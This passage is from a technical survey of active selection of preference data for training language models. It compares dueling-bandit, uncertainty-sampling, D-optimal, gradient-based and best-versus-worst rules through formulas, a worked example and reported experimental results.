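### When only the final result counts

A search engine's users suffer when it tries out a bad ranking, but reading bad responses is part of an annotator's job, and the developer cares only about what the labels achieve in the end. Two research groups have changed the bandit problem to reflect this difference, and both let the learner choose the prompt as well as the two responses.

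Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, judge the learner by the policy $\pi$ that it produces at the end, which names one response for each prompt. They measure the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt:

$$\max_{x}\ \Big[\max_{y}\ r(x,y) - r(x,\pi(x))\Big]$$

The learner isn't judged on the responses it shows along the way. The algorithm, AE-Borda, uses each response's *Borda value*, the probability that it beats a response chosen uniformly at random.

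1. Choose the prompt where the learner is least sure how good the best response is. This is the prompt with the largest difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound on the Borda values of its responses.
2. Choose as $y_1$ the response with the highest upper bound.
3. Choose $y_2$ at random.
4. Get the label and update the estimates.

Because $y_2$ is random, each label is a direct sample of $y_1$'s Borda value, and the learner only has to consider one response at a time. After $T$ labels, the policy selects the response with the highest lower bound the learner computed at any point for each prompt. Mehta and colleagues prove that the policy's worst shortfall is then at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a complexity measure like $\gamma_T$. They assume that the scores and Borda values are smooth functions of the prompt and response, and that a difference in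 scores always produces a comparable difference in Borda values.

A random opponent makes little sense when the options are all possible texts, because almost any sensible answer beats a random string of words. Mehta and colleagues therefore drop the Borda value in their version for language models. They train with DPO, estimate the model's uncertainty by switching off random units, and select data in batches. They report improvements of more than 13 per cent over baseline methods when labels are scarce. A random opponent makes more sense in a candidate pool, where every response comes from a language model. In the example, AE-Borda would probably choose B as $y_1$, since B has the highest upper bound, and pair it with a random response from the pool.

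In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue against choosing the opponent at random, because comparisons that involve poor responses are less useful than comparisons between good ones if the goal is to find the best response to each prompt. Their method, Neural-ADB, selects the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses. It then uses the rule from *Neural Dueling Bandits* to choose two different responses to that prompt, a greedy first one and an optimistic second one, so the pair it labels may not be the most uncertain pair.

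They prove that the worst shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$, which improves on the earlier limit by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d \log T}$. They tested the method on synthetic problems. They also cite a proof that choosing prompts uniformly at random can keep the shortfall from shrinking, so their result does not apply to loops that take prompts in random order.

In the example, Neural-ADB would choose A and B, as the low-regret rules do. Unlike those rules, it doesn't count the quality of the responses shown, but it still aims to find the best response to each prompt. Neither group's theory covers how much a language model would learn from training on the labelled pairs.

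## How does uncertainty sampling choose a pair?

With $\beta = 1$, none of the dueling-bandit rules chose D, because D had no chance of being the best response. Uncertainty sampling can choose such a response, because it chooses the pair whose label should improve the reward model most, even if both responses are poor. The idea comes from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label.

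Researchers use "uncertainty" for two different properties of a pair. A pair can be a *close call*, meaning that the predicted probability of one response being preferred is near one half. The probability itself can also be poorly known, which is called *epistemic uncertainty*. A prediction of 50 per cent can reflect either.

### Close calls

The usual measure of closeness is the entropy of the label, in bits:

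$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even match has an entropy of 1 bit, A against B has 0.98, and A against E has 0.13. A margin rule instead picks the pair with the smallest $|p-\tfrac12|$, or the smallest difference in score. Because a comparison has only two outcomes, all these measures rank the pairs in the same order. In the example, the most uncertain pair is A and B, at 57 per cent.

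David Lewis and William Gale trained text classifiers in a similar way in 1994. The method takes little compute because it needs only one score per response, not an ensemble. However, it doesn't account for how much the selector has already learned, and it favours near-copies. If a pool contains two almost identical answers, the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other is almost exactly one half, so the rule selects that pair for labelling.

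### Infomax

Infomax targets ignorance instead. Melikidze and colleagues measure it by the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the preference probability:

$$(y_1,y_2) = \arg\max_{y \neq y'}\ \big[\,\overline{p}(y \succ y') - \underline{p}(y \succ y')\,\big]$$

In the example, this rule picks C and D. C's chance of beating D lies between 33 and 94 per cent, a range of 61 percentage points, compared with 49 for A and B. D's score is the least certain in the pool and C's is the most certain, so C serves as a reference point for estimating D's score.

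The scores of B and D are more uncertain in total, but B is so far ahead that it would probably win. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, which narrows the interval to a width of 0.51. With $\beta = 2$ the order changes, and the interval for B and D is slightly wider than the one for C and D, at 0.92 against 0.90.

Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues instead use the variance of the heads' preference probabilities. With $p_k$ for head $k$'s probability that $y$ beats $y'$, the rule picks the pair with the largest

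$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k - \bar p\,\big)^2, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

If the heads' scores follow independent normal distributions with the means and spreads in the example, this version also picks C and D.

The two versions can disagree badly about near-copies. Suppose the pool contained a second copy of D. Every head would give both copies the same score, and so each a 50 per cent chance of winning, which makes the variance zero. But the bounds let the two scores vary separately, so they would put the probability between 5 and 95 per cent, a width of 0.91. The interval version would therefore choose the two copies over every other pair.

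Infomax can also use labels on responses that the selector has already ruled out as the best. In the example, the best response is still A or B, whichever of C and D wins. Dwaracherla and colleagues noted this limitation in 2024. It probably also helps explain Melikidze and colleagues' finding that infomax tends to pick responses from smaller and older models.

Whether such labels are wasted depends on what the reward model is for. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that alignment requires more than identifying the best of three responses, since a reward model can do that and still fail to distinguish the second from the third. A developer who uses the model only to pick the best of 100 responses has less need for those finer distinctions.

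### Expected information gain

Infomax measures how much the heads' probabilities vary. A more principled measure is the amount that a label would be expected to teach the selector about the reward model's weights. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this way of valuing experiments in 1956. In machine learning it is known as Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). With an ensemble, the estimate is

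$$U(y,y') = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

The first term is the entropy of the average forecast, which is high when the heads predict a close call and also when they disagree. The second is the average entropy of the individual forecasts, which is high only when the heads predict a close call. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement.

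In an ensemble of two heads, if both give a probability of 50 per cent, each term is 1 bit and the gain is zero. If one gives 10 per cent and the other 90, the average is still 50 per cent, but each head's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The gain is then 0.53 bits, because the label would be strong evidence for one head over the other. Entropy sampling would give these two cases the same score.

An early test on language models showed that a good score for individual pairs may not be enough to reduce the number of labels needed. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed pool of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People had already labelled these pairs, and the researchers revealed each label only when a rule selected its pair. BALD, which scores pairs individually, needed about as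 many labels as random selection.

Melo and colleagues attribute this to poor uncertainty estimates and to choosing pairs in batches. BALD scores each pair as if it were the only one being added. If one pair scores highly, so do similar pairs, and the batch fills up with near-repeats. Only about 70 per cent of the prompts in BALD's batches were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompt diversity. It picks the pair with the largest

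$$U(x,y,y') + \beta\,\hat H(X_{\text{train}} \cup \{x\})$$

where $\hat H$ estimates how widely the selected prompts spread over the language model's internal representation of text, and $\beta$ here sets the size of the bonus. A prompt earns a large bonus if it lies far from its neighbours and the method has selected few prompts near it. BAL-PM updates the bonus after every pick, which is cheap, but it recomputes $U$ only after each batch.

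BAL-PM needed about 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to predict human preferences equally well on the Reddit data. It needed about 68 per cent fewer on news summaries, which it had not trained on. The reduction on Reddit was nearly the same with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues did not train any language models on the selected pairs.

This gain comes largely from choosing prompts. In the loop that Melikidze and colleagues use, each prompt gets exactly one comparison, so every pair in a pool would receive the same diversity bonus, and the bonus could not change which pair the rule selects.

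### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Besides using an ensemble, one can measure uncertainty with the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of observations determines a model's weights. Statisticians have long used it to plan experiments, and *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies it to reward models.

Under Bradley-Terry, with Saha's linear scores and $z$ again the difference between two responses' features, the Fisher information from a set of labels is

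$$\mathcal I = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

Each label contributes $p(1-p)$ multiplied by the matrix $zz^\top$. The first factor is larger the more evenly matched the responses are. It is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 at 73 per cent and 0.018 at 98 per cent. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result shows little about the skill of either. The matrix depends on which features differ and by how much. If the two responses are identical, $z$ is zero and the label contributes nothing, so the formula gives little weight to the near-copies that entropy sampling favours.

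$\mathcal I$ is a matrix, so a selector must reduce it to a single number before it can compare pairs. D-optimal design maximises the determinant. With enough data, the plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid around the best estimate, with a volume proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det \mathcal I}$, so maximising the determinant minimises this volume. G-optimal design instead minimises the largest variance among the model's predictions.

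For example, suppose there are only two features, length and the use of examples. The labels so far have given 10 units of information about the weight on length and 1 unit about the weight on examples, so the determinant is 10. The selector can choose among three pairs:

- The responses differ by one unit in length and are evenly matched. The determinant rises to 10.25.
- The responses differ by one unit in the use of examples, and one has a 73 per cent chance of winning. The determinant rises to 11.97.
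- The responses differ by one unit in the use of examples, and one has a 98 per cent chance of winning. The determinant rises to 10.18.

Entropy sampling would choose the evenly matched pair, but D-optimality chooses the pair at 73 per cent, because the weight on examples is much less certain.

For a single new label, the determinant has a simple formula:

$$\det\big(\mathcal I + p(1-p)\,zz^\top\big) = \det(\mathcal I)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,v\big), \qquad v = z^\top \mathcal I^{-1} z$$

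Here $v$ is approximately the variance of the estimated score difference, so D-optimality chooses the pair with the largest $p(1-p)\,v$. When $v$ is small, expected information gain is also proportional to $p(1-p)\,v$, but the variance version of infomax is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2 v$, so it penalises lopsided pairs more heavily. A rule based on $v$ alone does not penalise them at all.

A neural reward model is not linear in any known features, so Shen and colleagues use the output of the second-to-last layer as the features and recompute them each time they retrain the network. Checking every possible batch of pairs would take far too long, so they rank pairs by how fast the determinant would change if that pair's weight changed slightly, then choose the highest-ranked ones. Because this method scores each pair separately, two nearly identical pairs can both be chosen.

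They compared eight selection rules on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless prompts, using responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. An existing reward model labeled the selected pairs. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and applied every rule to 20,000 possible pairs. They judged the resulting reward models on how well they ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and on the quality of the response they ranked first.

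D-optimal selection did best and varied least between runs, whether or not it used information from earlier rounds. It also did better with batches of 125 labels than with batches of 1,000. In a small two-dimensional demonstration, entropy sampling behaved much like random selection, while D-optimal selection often compared many points with the same one, similar to the use of C as a yardstick.

These experiments measured only reward models, and the annotator had no systematic bias relative to the evaluation scores. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that when a language model is the judge, active selection can expose biases that cancel out in a random sample.

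### How far is each pair from being settled?

D-optimality selects pairs to estimate all the weights precisely. Zhao and Jun argue that this is more than necessary if the reward model is used to predict which of two responses people prefer. Prediction then requires only the sign of each score difference, and a wide confidence interval still settles the sign if it lies entirely above zero.

Their greedy rule picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most before it excluded a tie. If $m$ is the margin of error on the estimated score difference, this is the pair with the largest

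$$m(y,y') - \big|\,r(x,y)-r(x,y')\,\big|$$

The first term measures uncertainty about the pair, and the second measures how close the two responses are. The result is positive only if the better response cannot yet be identified with confidence.

We can apply the rule to the example by using the sum of the two responses' margins for $m$. The difference between A and B lies between −0.8 and 1.4, so the interval must shrink by 0.8 points. The difference between C and D lies between −0.7 and 2.7, so it must shrink by 0.7. The rule narrowly picks A and B. With $\beta = 2$, A and B rank below C and D, which tie with B and D.

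The table compares the criteria on five of the ten pairs, with $\beta = 1$. The calculations of information gain and D-optimal value assume that the scores vary independently, and the one for information gain also assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

| Pair | Chance that the first wins | Infomax: interval width | Information gain, in bits | D-optimal value, $p(1-p)v$ | Zhao and Jun: margin minus gap |
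|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| C and D | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| D and E | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| B and D | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| A and E | 0.98 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 | −3.4 |

Zhao and Jun construct a case where choosing pairs only by the width of their intervals wastes many labels. There are $d$ pairs, each depending on a different weight. All but one have a score difference of 1, and the last has a small difference $\epsilon$. A rule that uses only width keeps labelling every pair until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

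The "nearly optimal" in their title refers to a more complicated algorithm. They prove a limit on the number of labels it needs, which depends on how hard the particular pairs are. The algorithm requires a bound in advance on how flat the sigmoid can get. It also labels every selected comparison a second time at the end, because the confidence bound in the proof does not hold for data selected using earlier labels. The greedy rule avoids both requirements but has no comparable general guarantee.

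On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the greedy rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection, close-call sampling, D-optimal design and APO (a rule by Das and colleagues that picks the pair with the widest interval). D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while close-call sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design ignoring the labels, but their formula for it depends on the labels through the estimated $p(1-p)$.

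The D-optimal result comes from a different task than that of Shen and colleagues, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. Zhao and Jun chose among existing pairs, with one pair per prompt, and measured how often the reward model predicted the preferred response. Shen and colleagues measured how well the reward model ranked hundreds of new responses. Zhao and Jun do not show how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

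### Buying a label only when it is needed

A selector can also use uncertainty to decide whether a pair needs a label at all. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) developed this idea first for linear scores, in an algorithm called APPO. Each round of APPO works as follows.

1. Fit the weights to the labels so far.
2. Pick $y_2$ at random, then choose as $y_1$ the response with the highest optimistic advantage over it.
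3. Compute the uncertainty $\lVert z \rVert_{V^{-1}}$ of this pair, as Saha does. If it is no higher than a threshold $\Gamma$, move on without buying a label.
4. Otherwise draw a new $y_1$ from the current policy, buy the label, and update the policy.

Ji and colleagues prove that APPO needs at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels, however many rounds it runs, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in score between a best response and one that is not the best. The total regret, counting only $y_1$, is at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta$. The developer must know $\Delta$ to set the threshold correctly, or try several values. In the 2025 journal version, they note that $\Delta$ is 0.5 on a ten-point scale in one common dataset.

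ADPO, their version for language models, uses the closeness of the two responses' scores instead of a measure of ignorance. It selects a pair for labelling only if the scores implied by the DPO-trained model differ by less than $\Gamma$. The 2024 version prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the explanation and the label counts make the intended rule clear. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, ADPO selects pairs for which the model's predicted probability that the first response is preferred is between 18 and 82 per cent. For other pairs, it trains the model on the model's own prediction, known as a pseudo-label.

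In the 2024 experiments, Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on a dataset of 62,000 pairs. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training | Labels bought | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
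| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO beat full DPO with about half the labels, but this is weak evidence for its way of choosing pairs. Ordinary DPO, which doesn't select pairs, had already made nearly all of its improvement by 35,700 labels. ADPO also trains on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own confident predictions. Without them, it did slightly worse than that DPO checkpoint despite using more labels, so its advantage seems to come from the pseudo-labels. The advantage also depends on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than full DPO. On the other five, it averaged 0.3 points lower.

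The journal version adds a second model, a second dataset and tests of open-ended answers. In it, Ji and colleagues report that ADPO matches or beats DPO with less than half the labels.

### Using the trained model's own gradients

The methods based on a separate reward model choose the same pairs regardless of which language model the developer trains on them. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that different models need different data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both models on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best result for one model and the worst for the other.

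ActiveDPO therefore takes its features from the language model in training. A gradient is the list of changes in a model's output for a small change in each of its weights. The method computes the gradient of the DPO score for each response and picks the pair with the largest

$$\big\lVert \nabla r_\theta(x,y) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y') \big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

Lin and colleagues adapt the uncertainty measure from *Neural Dueling Bandits* to the language model itself, so a pair scores highly if training on it would change the model's weights in a new direction. They update $V$ after every pick, which reduces the repetition that occurs with BALD.

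A full gradient has billions of entries, so the method computes gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses each one to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. It also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, which would otherwise depend on the length of the response.

In each round of the ActiveDPO experiments, the researchers generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and selected 50 for labelling. They tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on summarisation and long-form question answering. Models trained on ActiveDPO's pairs generally scored higher than those trained on pairs from random selection, APO or an earlier entropy-based method. However, the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the finished models, on 100 prompts per task, so the gains may partly reflect that model's preferences.

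*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reported much weaker results for ActiveDPO. Each label covered one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and every method was given 1,800 labels. Across three newer models and three datasets, ActiveDPO had a lower average reward than random selection in seven of nine cases, tied in one and scored 0.04 points higher in the other. Most of the differences were small, but with Llama 3.2 3B on a safety dataset, ActiveDPO scored 5.46 and random selection scored 8.27.

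Vu and colleagues point to something that the criterion leaves out. Let $q$ be the trained model's probability that the first response wins, and $p$ the annotator's. Averaged over the two possible labels, the DPO gradient is

$$(q-p)\,h$$

where $h$ is the direction in which the pair would change the weights. ActiveDPO looks for new directions $h$ but ignores the factor $q-p$. If the model already agrees with the annotator, the expected change is zero, however unusual the direction. Their own method multiplies the two parts together, using a separate estimate of $p$ for each objective. It had a higher average reward than random selection in all nine cases, though often by less than half a point.

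## How does best-versus-worst selection work, and must every candidate be labelled?

In the example, every uncertainty measure ranks the pair A and E last, because A is almost certain to win and the label would give the selector almost no new information. Best-versus-worst selection picks that pair because the model in training needs examples of a good response next to a bad one. The pair is useful for this even though the label only confirms the selector's prediction.

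The most direct way to find the best and worst responses is to have an annotator judge the whole pool.

### What a full ranking contains

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked each labeler to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt.

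A ranking of $K$ responses determines the preferred response in $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs are not independent, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. There are 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 separate comparisons could. One mistake can also affect several pairs, since a labeler who misreads one of nine responses and wrongly ranks it last can get up to eight pairs wrong.

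OpenAI found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass if the pairs were shuffled into one dataset, since each response then appeared in up to $K-1$ separate updates. It fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging their losses. This also takes less computation, because the reward model processes each response only once. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging prevents prompts with many responses from dominating training. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

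A developer can also train on the ranking itself. The Plackett-Luce model, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses for human rankings, extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $y_{(k)}$ is the response in place $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

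$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r(x,y_{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r(x,y_{(j)})}$$

With the mean scores from the example, the annotator ranks A first 48 per cent of the time and gives the exact order A, B, C, D, E 19 per cent of the time. Rafailov and colleagues derive a form of DPO for this model that can use full rankings without a separate reward model.

Later datasets replaced the human labelers with language models. For Nectar, the dataset behind the Starling-7B model, GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt, which gives 21 pairs. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used scores instead of a ranking. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses sampled from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It rated all four together, which helped it apply the same standard to each.

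### Keeping only two responses

Many developers keep just one pair per prompt for DPO. A common recipe for UltraFeedback, which Tunstall and colleagues used to train Zephyr in 2023, pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three at random.

Melikidze and colleagues include this recipe among their selection rules. They draw four of the 30 candidates at random, and the judge scores only those four. If the annotator's scores match the means in the example, this rule picks A and E 20 per cent of the time, but it picks A and B just as often. The preferred response is good, but the rejected one may not be much worse.

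Under the MaxMin rule, the judge scores all 30 candidates, and the rule keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Whole-number scores would leave many candidates tied near the top, so the score for each aspect is an average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gives each digit.

MaxMin keeps one of 435 pairs and discards the other 28 responses, which the judge has already scored. This loses all the judge's information about the middle of the pool, such as whether C is better than D. That information could help a reward model that has to rank ordinary responses. It matters less for DPO, which only needs pairs with one response to make more likely and one to make less likely.

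### Letting a reward model find the extremes

In *West-of-N*, whose name combines "best of N" and "worst of N", Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) aim to improve a reward model without collecting new labels. They use the labels they already have and a model's predictions.

1. Train a preference model on the existing labelled pairs.
2. Take a prompt without labels and sample $N$ responses from the language model that the reward model will later help to train. They used $N = 64$ in most experiments.
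3. Find the best and worst responses according to the preference model. Because this model compares two responses at a time, they run a tournament instead of checking all 2,016 pairs.
4. Add the pair to the training data as if an annotator had preferred the best response. Optionally, drop pairs when the preference model is less confident or the responses are unlikely under the language model.
5. Train a new reward model on an equal mixture of the original and the added pairs.

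The preference model is often wrong, with an accuracy of only 72.5 per cent on one dataset, but it is less likely to be wrong about extremes. To bound this error, Pace and colleagues assume that the model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than $\epsilon$. The selected pair has the highest predicted probability in the pool, so its true probability can be at most $2\epsilon$ below any other pair's. They conclude that, as the pool grows, the selected pair has the right label with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$, which is 90 per cent when $\epsilon = 0.05$.

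This guarantee holds only if the pool eventually contains a pair that everyone would label the same way and the error stays small for every possible response. The second condition is hard to ensure because searching through many responses tends to find the ones that the model overrates. Pace and colleagues mention this risk but saw no sign of it with up to 64 responses.

They used a dataset of Reddit summaries to compare several ways of adding pairs. The table gives the new reward model's accuracy on human preferences, and how often the summary it chose from 64 beat an ordinary summary from the same language model. A separate preference model judged the summaries.

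| Pairs added to the human labels | Accuracy | Win rate of the chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst responses | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Only the best-versus-worst pairs improved both measures. Random pairs probably did harm because the preference model labelled pairs that were close in quality as well as pairs with a clear winner. Across the datasets, adding West-of-N pairs helped about as much as adding the same number of human labels, or more. The gains were smaller when the original preference model was less accurate.

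### The delta learning hypothesis

West-of-N looks for good responses as well as bad ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether the good response has to be good at all. Their hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs with both of these properties:

- The preferred response is no better than what the model in training can already produce, so training the model to imitate it does not help and may do harm.
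- Training the model to prefer it to the rejected response still improves the model, and takes it beyond the level of the preferred response.

They call the difference in quality the delta. The hypothesis is that some such pairs exist, which is a weaker claim than that any quality gap will help.

In their simplest test, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per response, and they trained it on responses with only two or three.

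| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards using three headings, but DPO took it far beyond anything in the data, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs taught the model to use more headings without showing it how many were enough. Going beyond the data in this way is useful when the pairs favour more correct responses, but harmful when they favour more headings.

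In the next experiment, which used general quality, Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own responses to those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, so no preferred response was better than what it could already write. The smaller model may still have written the better response to some prompts, which would make those preferences wrong. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It fell to 62.7 when the model was trained to imitate its own responses instead, and to 63.2 when the preferences were reversed.

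#### Pairs without an annotator

The largest test used the training data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had collected responses to 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the responses and did not have the new ones scored. For each prompt, a small model wrote the preferred response and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected response.

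| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, but training with its responses was enough to match the results from the original data. Model size was also a fairly good substitute for a judge. When GPT-4o compared the responses in the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed with the size-based label 80.5 per cent of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9.

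Model size is a less reliable guide on some tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) examines pairs where exactly one response matches the known answer. The larger model was right in 84 to 89 per cent of these pairs on search tasks, but in only about 66 per cent on reasoning tasks. Training on one set of pairs, from 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of a search model, made a stronger model slightly worse.

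#### Why two weak models can teach a stronger one

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. In their setting, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the correct weights, and a higher cosine of this angle means higher accuracy. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher.

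Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's answers moves its weights in the direction of the stronger teacher's weights minus the weaker teacher's. This direction points partly towards the correct weights, because the stronger teacher is closer to them. It also contains the two teachers' errors, which could reinforce the student's own. The student improves, given suitable training settings, if

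$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where $e$ measures how far the teachers' errors line up with the student's. For example, suppose the student is right 80 per cent of the time, the stronger teacher 67 per cent and the weaker teacher 60 per cent. The cosines are then about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the left side is 0.072. If the errors are unrelated and there are 1,000 weights, the right side is typically only about 0.02 in size, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two poor teachers can therefore improve a better student, as long as training stops before the student picks up too many of their errors.

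Language models may not meet this condition so easily. They learn from much of the same text, so a student and its teachers could well share errors.

### DRTS and DeltaUCB

Melikidze and colleagues include a version of the label-free recipe called DeltaQwen, which always prefers the response from Qwen 3 32B to the one from Qwen 3 0.6B. It requires a model family whose larger members are known to be better at the task, and it ignores the other 28 responses in the pool. Their two new rules instead use the whole pool to find a pair with a large quality gap. The ensemble predicts which responses are best and worst, and the annotator compares only those two.

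Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) works like DTS, except that it uses the second set of guesses to pick the worst response instead of the best.

1. For each response, draw a score at random between its lower and upper bounds. Take the response with the highest draw.
2. Draw new scores for all the responses. Take the response with the lowest draw.
3. If both steps gave the same response, repeat step 2. After a fixed number of failed attempts, choose the second response at random.
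4. Send the two responses to the annotator. The winner becomes the preferred response, even if it is the one that the rule expected to lose.

DeltaUCB uses no random draws. It picks the pair with the highest optimistic chance of a win:

$$(y_1,y_2) = \arg\max_{y \neq y'}\ \overline{p}(y \succ y') = \arg\max_{y \neq y'}\ \sigma\big(\overline{r}(x,y) - \underline{r}(x,y')\big)$$

The sigmoid always rises with the difference, so this usually means taking the response with the highest upper bound and the response with the lowest lower bound. If a very uncertain response has both bounds, the rule has to pair it with another response.

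In the example with $\beta = 1$, DRTS picks A and E about 67 per cent of the time and B and E about 30 per cent. In the remaining cases, D has the lowest draw. DeltaUCB always picks B and E, because B's upper bound of 3.5 is higher than A's 3.3. This gives B an optimistic 99.2 per cent chance of beating E, only slightly above A's 99.0 per cent.

Both rules still explore, since a wide interval makes a response more likely to be selected as best or worst. With $\beta = 2$, D's lower bound falls to −2.5, below E's −1.6, and DeltaUCB switches to B and D. DRTS selects D as the worst response in about a quarter of its draws. D's mean score is 1.5 points higher than E's, so the resulting pair may have a much smaller quality gap than the one the rule used to select it. The label then helps correct the estimates for D and similar responses.

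Melikidze and colleagues had already scored every response for their experiments, so they could check the scores of the responses each rule selected. These are the judge's average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for responses to the UltraFeedback prompts.

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 |
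| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.70 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| MaxMin | 4.92 | 1.60 | 3.32 |

DRTS achieves 84 per cent of MaxMin's gap and DeltaUCB achieves 78 per cent, although with both methods the annotator judges only two responses per prompt. The reward model on which their ensemble is built had already been trained on millions of preference pairs, which probably made the best and worst responses easier to find. The UltraFeedback recipe's gap is no larger than that of random selection. Most responses in these pools score well, so the random response it pairs with the best of four is usually good too, whereas random selection draws two responses and always rejects the worse one.

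### Are extreme pairs too easy?

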